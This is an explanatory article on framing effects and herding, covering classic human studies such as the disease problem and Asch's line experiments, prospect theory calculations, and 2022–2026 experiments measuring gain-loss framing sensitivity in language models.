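# Herding and Framing Effects in Language Model Judgements

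## What people do with gain-loss wording and with crowds

A framing effect is a change in choice or judgement caused by describing the same facts in different words. Herding is following other people's choices or opinions instead of one's own evidence. Psychologists and economists have studied both in people for decades. They have studied framing mainly with questionnaires about risky choices, and herding with staged group experiments and mathematical models of people who act one after another. In the 2020s researchers began to give similar tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs produce text piece by piece from patterns in a very large body of writing.

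People now ask these models about medical treatments, investments and other risks, so it matters whether an answer depends on how the question is phrased or on a passing remark about what most people think. Many experiments on models reuse materials from older studies of humans. They often use the human results as the standard too, so a model counts as human-like if its answers shift the way people's do. The effects in humans are smaller and less uniform than in textbook accounts.

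### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave a short questionnaire in class to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and then choose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 students read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, while another group of 155 read about them in terms of deaths.

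| Wording | Programme | Outcome as described | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A (sure) | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| Gain | B (gamble) | 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 of saving nobody | 28% |
| Loss | C (sure) | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Loss | D (gamble) | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do | 78% |

Programmes A and C are the same, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. B and D are the same gamble, and all four programmes leave 200 people alive on average. But 72% of the students chose the sure option under gain wording, and 22% chose it under loss wording. The framing gap, which is the percentage choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording, was 50 percentage points. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

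Neither preference is a mistake on its own. In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, a chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, but the chooser decides how much each outcome is worth. A minister who most dreads the outcome in which everyone dies can reasonably pick A, but must then pick C as well. Economists call this requirement description invariance, meaning that equivalent descriptions of a problem should produce the same preference. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment could not show that any individual was inconsistent, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched with the wording.

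All this assumes that the two wordings are equivalent, which some researchers dispute. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions mention survivors, deaths or both.

### Prospect theory, with the numbers put in

Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect with prospect theory, which divides a choice into two stages. In the first, the decision maker adopts a reference point, a neutral state from which outcomes count as gains or losses. "Saved" suggests counting from 600 deaths, so that every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests counting from no deaths, so that every death is a loss. In the second stage, the decision maker evaluates the options with two curves.

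The value function turns outcomes into subjective value. It flattens with distance from the reference point, so the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same goes for losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. The weighting function turns probabilities into decision weights, giving small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little.

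For numbers one has to go to the later version of the theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted both curves to the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with sure sums of money over three one-hour sessions. For an outcome x and a probability p, the fitted curves are:

- Value of a gain: v(x) = x^0.88
- Value of a loss: v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88
- Weight of a probability: w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses

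Under the gain wording, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 200^0.88, or about 106. Saving 600 has a value of about 278, and the weight of a one-third probability is 0.336, so the gamble scores about 94 (the outcome in which nobody survives adds zero), which is less than the sure option.

Under loss wording, the value of 400 certain deaths is −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −439. The value of losing all 600 people is about −627. The gamble has a two-thirds probability of that outcome, but the probability is weighted as only 0.564, so the gamble's value is about −353. This is less bad than −439, so the preference switches to the gamble.

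The bend in the value function is enough by itself to flip the preference, because the flip remains when one replaces the decision weights with the plain probabilities. The gamble then scores about 93 for gains and −418 for losses. The weighting function hardly matters for gains, where the decision weight of 0.336 is almost exactly one third, but it helps the gamble a good deal for losses. Loss aversion contributes nothing to the flip, although people often explain the disease problem by saying that losses hurt more than gains please. That is true in prospect theory, but the factor of 2.25 multiplies both options under loss wording, so it doesn't change which one scores higher. Without it, the sure option would score −195 and the gamble −157.

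The calculation illustrates the theory more than it tests it. The parameters come from gambles over money rather than lives, and the theory has no formal rule for the first stage, so the reader of the problem has to supply the reference points. The theory also has no built-in account of error. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone with these parameters will choose A and D, but more than a fifth of each group chose the other option. Evidence has also gone against one of its sharper predictions. Because people overweight small probabilities, a long-shot rescue should be attractive under gain wording, and the usual pattern should reverse. Kühberger and colleagues pooled more than 40 disease-type studies in 1999 and found no such reversal at low probabilities.

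### Three effects that are easy to confuse

The disease problem is a case of risky-choice framing, which varies the wording of a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* that the framing literature looked contradictory partly because researchers were using one word for several things. Attribute framing describes a single feature positively or negatively, as when a surgeon quotes an 80% success rate or a 20% failure rate, and researchers usually measure how favourably people rate the thing described. (Their third kind, goal framing, concerns how persuasive a message is.) Attribute-framing tasks don't involve a gamble, so prospect theory's account of risk attitudes hardly applies. The common explanation is simply that a positive label brings positive associations to mind.

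The reflection effect differs from a framing effect because the facts themselves change. Tversky and Kahneman showed it in 1981 with money. When offered a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, 84% of 150 respondents took the sure gain. When faced with a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000, 87% of the same people took the gamble. The bend in the value function explains both this pattern and the one in the disease problem. But winning $240 and losing $750 are different events, so someone can be cautious with the first and bold with the second without being inconsistent. An experiment that turns real gains into real losses therefore measures attitudes to risk, even if its title calls it framing.

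People's answers to that pair of money questions do show a different kind of error, however. The respondents answered both questions together, and 73% combined the sure gain with the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. In another group of 126, some of whom played for much smaller sums of real money, 60% chose the worse combination. When a separate group of 86 saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

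So in some problems, a change of presentation reveals that a choice is plainly inferior. The disease problem has no correct answer in this sense. Someone who prefers A and D has to give up one of them to be consistent, but the problem gives no basis for choosing which. Likewise, a language model that makes the switch gives two inconsistent answers, though neither is wrong by itself.

### How large the effect is in people

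Fifty points is an unusually large framing gap. The most direct check is *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), in which dozens of laboratories used the same procedure to repeat 13 psychological effects, including the disease problem, in 36 samples totalling 6,344 participants. The framing effect had a Cohen's d (the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation) of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original experiment. When choices split about evenly overall, a d of 0.60 corresponds to a framing gap of just under 30 points. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and never significantly reversed. It also hardly varied, with no detectable difference between online and laboratory participants or between those in the United States and elsewhere.

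Meta-analyses, which pool many separate studies, give figures that depend on which studies they include. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis found a d of 0.31 across more than 200 effect sizes from about 30,000 participants, but many of the designs it included look little like the disease problem. When Steiger and Kühberger repeated the analysis in 2018 and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate rose to 0.52. Piñon and Gambara's *A meta-analytic review of framming effect* pooled 51 studies from 1997 to 2003 and found 0.437 for risky-choice framing and 0.260 for attribute framing. For disease-type problems in particular, the 1999 analysis by Kühberger and colleagues found that 63% chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording.

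The largest samples date from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when respondents were living through a real epidemic. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries. The framing effect was larger than in the data of Klein and colleagues, and larger among respondents who reported more stress or more worry about the virus. Its size also varied substantially between countries, which fits poorly with the uniform results of the earlier project, though most of that project's samples were American. Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, found the effect in every one of 49 countries, but they used the same survey, so their result is not independent confirmation. The survey recruited respondents through social media, and nearly three quarters of those in the analysis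 by Rachev and colleagues were women.

A fair human benchmark for the disease problem is therefore a gap of roughly 20 to 30 points. A language model with a gap of 45 points looks slightly less susceptible than the students of 1981, but considerably more susceptible than the people in the replications.

### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the classic experiments on conformity, which means changing an answer towards the one that others give, in the 1950s. A student joined a group of people who seemed to be fellow volunteers but were working for Asch. The experimenter showed them one card with a single line and another with three, and each person said aloud which of the three matched the single line. The student spoke last or nearly last. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the rest of the group all gave the same wrong answer.

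The task was easy enough that people who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority went along with its wrong answer on about 37% of the critical rounds. About a quarter of these students never gave in, and a few gave in nearly every time.

Asch then varied the group. Participants erred on only 3.6% of rounds when they faced one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, and adding more opponents made little further difference. One ally who gave the right answer cut conformity to about a quarter of its former level, a far larger effect than removing one or two people from a large majority. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2023 with 210 participants and found a similar error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money.

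When Asch interviewed the students afterwards, some said they had come to believe the group must be right. Others had known it was wrong but had not wanted to stand out. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these two motives informational influence, which means treating other people's answers as evidence, and normative influence, which means going along to avoid disapproval. Only the first is aimed at getting the answer right. Asch's design makes the two hard to tell apart because both produce the same spoken answer.

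### When following the crowd is reasonable

Asch's students could see the lines for themselves, but people often can't see the answer directly, and then a crowd may know something they don't. In two 1992 papers, economists worked out what happens when sensible people learn from each other, one after another.

Abhijit Banerjee's example is a choice between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. What everyone knows in advance very slightly favours A. Each diner also has a private signal, which is evidence only they have, such as a friend's report, and all the signals are equally reliable. Suppose nearly everyone's signal favours B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes there. The second diner infers the first diner's signal from this choice. It cancels out their own signal for B, so the slight general preference decides and they choose A too. The second diner would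 have chosen A with either signal, so the third diner learns nothing from that choice and faces the same situation as the second, as does everyone after them. Each diner reasons soundly, but they all end up at A even though their combined evidence favours B.

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch used the term "information cascade" for a run of decisions in which each person acts the same way regardless of their private signal. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, and each sees what the earlier people did but not why. Early decisions reveal private signals. Once the visible decisions lean far enough to one side, they outweigh any single signal, and every later adoption is imitation. A long run of adoptions may therefore reflect hardly more information than the first few people had. The model also explains why fads can collapse quickly.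 Everyone can work out that the cascade rests on little evidence, so a small amount of new public information may be enough to end it.

In laboratory experiments, people tend to follow others too little, which is not what one would guess from Asch. In 2010 Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments in which participants received private signals and watched others choose. On average, they abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded about two to one, although they would have earned more by abandoning it at anything better than even odds. People may therefore resist a group that has better information than they do, even if they give way to a group about something they can plainly see.

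Herding can be sensible or mistaken, and a change of answer does not show which. A pure change of wording gives no reason to change one's mind, so a systematic shift between equivalent descriptions is inconsistent whatever one's attitude to risk. Other people's views, however, can be evidence, so a doctor who learns that nine colleagues read a scan differently ought to become less confident. How far to move depends on how good one's own evidence is, how well informed the others are and whether they reached their views independently. An experiment that adds a stated consensus to a question (what a majority, a group of peers or experts think) and finds that answers moved has measured influence. To call the movement an error, the experimenter also has to know how strong the consensus was as evidence.

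### Terms for experiments on models

A prompt is the text that a model receives, here usually a short scenario followed by a question. A run is one fresh query with no memory of earlier ones, and repeated runs of the same prompt show how much the answers vary by chance. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next piece of text. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely piece, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. A conversational model answers directly, while a reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

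The difference between the last two depends partly on settings. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand, in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models disease-type problems 30 times in each condition, with a new conversation for every run and a temperature of 1.0. They turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning step so that all six would answer directly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, set the temperature to 0.0 when testing GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, so that each prompt would produce a repeatable answer.

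The 72% in the 1981 disease problem is a share of people, each of whom answered once. When a model picks the sure option in 72% of its runs at a temperature of 1.0, the percentage describes how much one system's answer varies between runs. At a temperature of zero, repeating a prompt adds almost nothing, so a percentage has to count different prompts. A model may also give nearly the same answer in every run, in which case a modest effect of wording can switch it from almost always choosing the sure option to almost never choosing it. The framing gap will then be larger than any seen in a crowd of people, because people start out disagreeing with each other.

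## Choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble

An experimenter gives the disease problem to a language model in two prompts, one with the gain wording and one with the loss wording. Both end with a request for a single letter, A or B. The experimenter sends each prompt many times and counts the answers.

Models often favour an option because of its place in the list, so the position of the sure option has to be randomised in each run. Otherwise, a habit of answering A could be mistaken for caution. If the test covers several topics, each topic also has to be described in terms of both gains and losses. A model that is cautious about an outbreak described in lives saved but takes risks with a wildfire described in hectares lost may simply treat people and trees differently. Experimenters therefore add a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts but the opposite wording.

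In the experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in all 120 runs under gain wording but in only 46 of 120 runs (38%) under loss wording. The framing gap is therefore 100 − 38 = 62 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 52 to 70. Most of the interval's width comes from the loss runs, where 46 sure choices in 120 are consistent with an underlying rate of about 30% to 47%. More runs would narrow the interval, but they would not show how the model would answer about a flood or a lawsuit, because the interval covers only chance variation between runs of these particular prompts.

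### Early tests, 2022 to 2024

GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, was the first model tested systematically on the disease problem. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) varied the gamble's odds of success. Near the original odds of one in three, GPT-3 took the gamble 11.3% of the time under "save" wording and 60.0% of the time under "die" wording. This framing gap of 49 points is almost the same as the gap among students in the 1981 study. Averaged over all the odds tested, the gap was 29 points.

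Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, reported a framing effect in the same model. The result came from bare money gambles, although Chandramouli and Gernand cite it as a result on classic vignettes. In the gain version of one problem, the player receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the loss version, the player receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-3's probability of choosing the gamble was 0.52 in the gain version and 0.62 in the loss version. The shift was much larger when the outcomes themselves changed sign, but that is a reflection effect rather than a framing effect. The probability of choosing an 80% chance of $4,000 over a sure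 $3,000 was 0.28 when these were winnings and 0.69 when they were losses.

In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave the disease problem to chatbots that the public was using. They tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023 and again in August, when they added GPT-4. Each chatbot switched programmes with the wording the first time it faced the problem, but in August an updated Bard gave the same answer to both versions. This is very weak evidence that Bard had improved, because Talboy and Fuller asked one-off questions. A chatbot that answered at random would switch programmes half the time, so a single switch is also very weak evidence of a framing effect. Their prompt also told the chatbots to imagine being human, which could pull the answers towards the human pattern.

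Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs*, used far more prompts and wrote new material to avoid problems that might have appeared in the models' training data. However, they tested a different kind of framing. They described a college applicant and asked either "would you admit this student?" or "would you reject this student?" GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of applicants under the first question and 78.0% under the second. This is a serious inconsistency, but the task involves no choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. A general tendency to decline whatever the question proposes would produce the same pattern. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, admitting 68.5% and 52.0% respectively. Warning GPT-4 to be mindful of cognitive bias did not reduce the difference between its answers, which grew slightly to 47 points. When GPT-4 first rewrote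 the question to remove anything that might bias a reviewer, the difference fell to 1 point.

### Six models and four scenarios

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand combined repeated runs, random option order and mirrored scenarios in one design. They also tested whether wording matters less when a model can read more about the options before it chooses. They used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, all well behind the best models of that month. All six answered directly, and reasoning models may behave quite differently, since *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found them largely insensitive to gain-loss wording.

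Each scenario puts 600 units at risk. The sure option keeps a third of them, and the gamble keeps all or nothing.

| Topic | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gamble's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 200 people saved | 400 people die | 1 in 3 |
| Reserve fund | $200,000 preserved | $400,000 lost | 10% to 50% |
| Storm and city equipment | 200 units saved | 400 units lost | 1 in 3 |
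| Wildfire | 200 hectares saved | 400 hectares lost | 10% to 50% |

If the gamble has a one in three chance of success, both options keep 200 units on average. When the chance is given as a range, the gamble's average depends on which value in the range one assumes. At the midpoint of 30%, the gamble keeps an average of 180 units, slightly fewer than the sure option. As in the disease problem, neither choice is wrong.

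The extra reading came on seven cards, titled Cost, Benefits, Timing, Reliability, Worst case, Side effects and Who is affected. Each card had one line about the sure option and one about the gamble. In three of the four conditions, the model saw the scenario and the card titles, asked for cards up to a limit of two, three or four depending on the condition, read them and then chose an option. In the fourth, it answered at once, without cards. The models nearly always opened as many cards as the limit allowed.

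Chandramouli and Gernand also wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario. They ran every combination of scenario, version and card limit 30 times on each model, so each model made 1,920 choices. They excluded one GPT-4o run in which the model kept naming cards instead of following the instructions, which left 11,519 choices in all. Their main comparison leaves out the paraphrases, so that every topic counts equally under both wordings.

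| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain / loss | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

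(Gaps are in percentage points, computed before rounding.)

Without cards, every model chose the sure option more often under gain wording than under loss wording, as people do, with gaps of 27 to 79 percentage points. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell within the 20 to 30 points typical of people, though the model figures are shares of runs, not shares of people. Under gain wording, all the models usually took the sure option. They differed mainly under loss wording, where Llama 4 Maverick took it in 5% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 70%.

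### Does more information cure framing?

In all six models, the gap was smaller with two cards than with none. Before running most of the experiment, Chandramouli and Gernand had decided that a gap under 10 points would matter little in practice. They counted a gap as this small only if its whole confidence interval lay between −10 and 10. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, two met this criterion (GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two). Six others were too uncertain to classify, and in the remaining ten the wording still made a clear difference.

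Reading more cards did not always make a model less sensitive to wording. Qwen3's gap rose from 2 points with two cards to 10 with four. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 points without cards to 36 with two, then rose to 66 with four.

Even in the models whose gaps did shrink, the cards may have worked by making the gamble look bad. On the outbreak's Timing card, the sure option takes effect immediately and the gamble after about two weeks. On the Side effects card, the sure option has mild, well-documented side effects and the gamble has unknown ones. Only the Benefits card gives an advantage of the gamble, and most models chose Worst case and Reliability, which restate the gamble's downside and uncertainty. A model that leans towards gambling under loss wording therefore reads mostly reasons against it, and makes more safe choices even if it is as sensitive to the wording as before.

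The regressions in the paper suggest that something like this happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measure the effect of wording on the odds of a safe choice, meaning the number of safe choices for every risky one. Loss wording divided Gemini's odds by about eight both without cards and with four cards, although the gap in percentage points fell from 27 to 7. The same change in odds produces a smaller gap in percentage points when the share of safe choices is closer to 100%. Dividing the odds by eight turns a 95% share into 70%, but it turns a 99% share into about 93%. Loss wording lowered the odds of a safe choice for all six models at every card limit, except for Qwen3 at two cards, where the effect was too small to detect. The smaller gaps still matter to someone who only wants the same answer to both versions, but they are poor evidence that a model has stopped responding to the wording.

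The cards also mixed gain and loss wordings. Benefits cards list what each option saves and Worst case cards list what it loses, so a model that opened both read the same outcomes described both ways before choosing. That could reduce the framing effect even without the new facts.

Another difficulty is that the model replied once without cards, but with cards it first named some titles and answered in a later turn. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) showed in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* that an extra turn can matter even when it contains nothing biased. They tested eight models on nine biases, including framing, and put a neutral user message before the question. The average bias score rose in seven models and fell in one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For GPT-4o, which Chandramouli and Gernand also tested, the change was small, from 0.378 to 0.397 on a scale of 0 to 1. Since the extra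 turn usually raised the scores, the change of format could as easily have hidden part of the cards' effect as exaggerated it.

Comparing a limit of two cards with a limit of four avoids this problem, because both use the same format. From two cards to four, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini. Measuring the effect of the information itself would require cards that favour neither option.

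### One scenario and a few words

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had gaps of 0 to 2 points on the four original scenarios whenever they had cards. These scenarios present the outbreak and the fund as gains, and the storm and the wildfire as losses. An experimenter who tested only these would have concluded that reading nearly eliminates the framing effect in both models. But on the mirrored scenarios, GPT-4.1's gap was 22 points with two cards, 12 with three and 7 with four, and GPT-4o's was 29, 17 and 10 points, respectively.

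Almost all of the difference came from one text, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards available, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option there in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59 of 90. In every other scenario, both models chose it at least 96.7% of the time. Without the outbreak topic, the gap with cards was at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and 3 points for GPT-4o. For the weaker models, the difference was not concentrated in the outbreak text. When the wording was in losses, GPT-4o-mini gambled even more readily with the reserve fund than with the outbreak.

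Small changes of phrasing also moved the results. The paraphrases kept every number and the gain or loss wording, and made only changes such as "200 people are saved for certain" to "200 people will definitely be saved". Without cards, the gap differed between the original and its paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With cards, the spread was 12 points or less in four models and up to 20 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 35 to 48 in GPT-4o-mini. Each version had 60 runs per wording, so chance explains a spread of a few points but not one of 50. A gap measured with a single pair of prompts, as in most of the early tests, therefore depends as much on those prompts as on the model.

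### The 198 students

Chandramouli and Gernand gave the same scenarios and cards to students at Penn State University in October 2026. After removing 14 people who rushed through the survey, they had 198 participants and 792 decisions. The students could open up to four cards, one at a time, and decided when to stop.

| Cards opened | Safe choices, gain | Safe choices, loss | Gap (95% interval) |
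|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% | 19 (8 to 30) |
| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% | −4 (−18 to 12) |
| 4 | 67% | 61% | 6 (−6 to 17) |

The students' 19-point gap in the top row is close to the usual human range, but it is not directly comparable to the models' 27 to 79 points. The students saw only the original four scenarios, always in the same order. The outbreak and the fund came first, as gains, and the storm and the wildfire came last, as losses. The 19 points therefore combine the effect of wording with any effect of the scenarios themselves, such as people seeing an epidemic differently from a storm, and of reaching the end of a survey. GPT-4.1 shows how misleading it can be to use only the original scenarios. With two cards, its gap was at most 2 points on those scenarios, compared with 22 on the mirrored ones.

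The students also opened fewer cards as they went on. They read all four in 54% of the gain decisions and 34% of the loss decisions, so the top row contains 112 gain decisions and 213 loss decisions, many of them perhaps from people who were getting tired or bored. The table can't show that reading protects people from framing, because those who opened four cards may have been more careful to begin with. The statistical evidence for a difference between light and heavy readers is also weak, since one reasonable method gave a p-value of 0.03 and another gave 0.06.

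### The textbook problem

The outbreak text that misled GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o closely resembles the disease problem, which appears in many textbooks and articles. The models may have been repeating a familiar pattern. They may also have reacted to the mention of deaths, because the other loss scenarios concern only money, equipment and trees. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation.

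Binz and Schulz warned in 2022 that GPT-3's training data probably included the famous vignettes or similar texts. GPT-3 gave a human-like answer to all 12 of the vignettes they tried, but slight changes could make it answer wrongly. In a well-known logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, it answered correctly, but got the answer wrong when the same cards were listed in a different order.

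Memorisation could distort a framing test in either direction. Discussions of the disease problem usually report what most people choose and then explain that the two versions are equivalent. A model that has memorised the usual choices may switch between versions, as the students in the 1981 study did, while one that has memorised the explanation may be consistent only on this problem.

A newer system shows why it helps to test an edited version of the problem as well. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested Jev 1.13.0, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text, between 30 September and 5 October 2026. On the original problem, Jev chose the sure option in 100% of gain runs and 97% of loss runs. This framing gap of 3 points, compared with 50 in the original human study, makes Jev look almost immune to framing.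 But loss wording raised the probability of the gamble by 34 points, from roughly 5% to roughly 40%. Because Jev chooses the option with the higher probability, a shift that stops short of 50% does not change its choice. The shift would still matter to any software that acts on the probabilities themselves, for instance by passing uncertain cases to a person.

Imperatrice and colleagues then ran an edited version with the same structure. Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 runs, and loss wording now lowered the probability of the gamble by 11 points on average. A general tendency to take risks when reading about losses should have shifted the probability in the same direction in both versions. Jev's response to the original therefore seems to depend on something specific to that text. Memorisation would explain this, but other differences between the two scenarios might as well. The contrast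 was starker in another of their tasks, which asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The first is always at least as likely. Jev answered the classic version correctly in all 500 runs and an edited version incorrectly in all 500.

### Newer general-purpose models

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which also appeared in November 2026, tested wording more broadly and on larger models. The researchers offered Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 to find the point at which each model was indifferent. They then repeated this with 37 rewordings of the prompt, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%", and with 31 added sentences that should make no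 difference, such as a remark that a financial advisor would review the answer.

With the most extreme fifth of the variants excluded, the indifference points of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not change, and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash changed by less than 0.01 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was less stable, with an indifference point that varied by 0.86 tokens across the rewordings and 0.91 across the added sentences, and moved by 0.95 when the options were swapped. Older OpenAI models in the same study were less stable than newer ones, so sensitivity to incidental wording seems to have declined, at least in that family.

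This is still not a test of gain-loss framing, because every outcome was a gain. The stability also may not carry over to the disease problem. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models are stable because they calculate. The gamble pays 10 on average, half of 20, so a sure 11 is better and a sure 9 is worse, however the prompt is worded. In the disease problem, both options save 200 people on average, so the choice has to depend on something other than the calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues expect language models to show framing effects like those of people.

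## Whether the two wordings say the same thing

Different answers to two wordings are inconsistent only if the wordings are equivalent. Researchers usually mean logical equivalence, which holds when both descriptions are true in exactly the same possible situations. The sure options in the disease problem meet this standard if 600 people are at risk, each either survives or dies, and the numbers are exact. Some critics reject the assumption that the numbers are exact. Others argue that even logically equivalent sentences can convey different information.

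### Exactly 200, or at least 200

In ordinary speech a number often sets a minimum. Someone who says "I have $20" when a friend asks to borrow $20 may well have $50. The psychologist David Mandel argues that many people read the disease problem this way. On that reading, "200 people will be saved" allows for more survivors and "400 people will die" for more deaths, so the first is the better option.

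Suppose a reader thinks that every number from the minimum up to 600 is equally likely. On average, programme A then saves 400 people, while programme C leaves 100 alive. The gamble specifies what happens to all 600 people in either outcome, so its average stays at 200 saved. A reader who wants the most survivors should therefore choose the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording, which is the textbook pattern.

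Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, describes a 2014 experiment in which participants chose between two plans for 600 people in a war-torn region. Afterwards, 64% said they had taken the number in the sure option to mean "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least", and 76% of participants chose the option that was better under their own reading. However, they reported their readings after choosing, so some may have picked a reading that fitted their choice.

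Participants read the numbers differently when the text changed. When the sure option covered all 600 people ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), only 24% read the number as a minimum, and Mandel found no framing effect. In another version, participants learned that only 200 doses of vaccine would be available, and most read "200 saved" as a maximum and "400 die" as a minimum. These readings make the two wordings equivalent again, because if at most 200 of the 600 people survive, at least 400 die. An earlier experiment by Jou and colleagues found no framing effect with the vaccine explanation.

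A simpler test is to add the word "exactly". Mandel did this too and found no statistically significant framing effect. But each condition had only about 38 people, and the drop in the framing gap compared with the original wording could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.29). In *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect despite the word. They also reported results from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who runs the disease problem in class every year with "exactly" in the materials.

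The largest of these tests is reported in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026). In it, 1,697 American adults were each given four scenarios, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some participants saw the standard wording, and others saw both options described in full, which should remove any doubt about whether a number is a minimum.

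| Test | Sure option, gain | Sure option, loss | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" (250 students) | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| DeKay, standard wording | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| DeKay, both options in full | 75% | 65% | 10 |

Earlier studies usually found that full descriptions eliminate the effect, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison, while DeKay's had 477. Incomplete descriptions therefore seem to account for more than half of the usual gap, but not all of it. The "at least" reading may account for less than that, because a full description also presents the good and bad news together under either wording. DeKay suggests that the remaining gap arises because "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved".

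The "at least" reading also fits some problems badly. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) find it implausible for gambles over money in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, since few people would take a sure $500 to mean $500 or more. Fisher (2020) points out in *Rationalising Framing Effects* that the reading excuses a choice only if the number really has that meaning in context. Someone who reads an exact number as a minimum has made a different error.

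A language model trained on human text could learn to read numbers as minimums, and switching between programmes would then make sense. This is unlikely to explain GPT-3's gap of 49 points, because the prompts in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* already contained the word "exactly". Unless GPT-3 ignored that word, it was not responding to the possibility that more people would survive.

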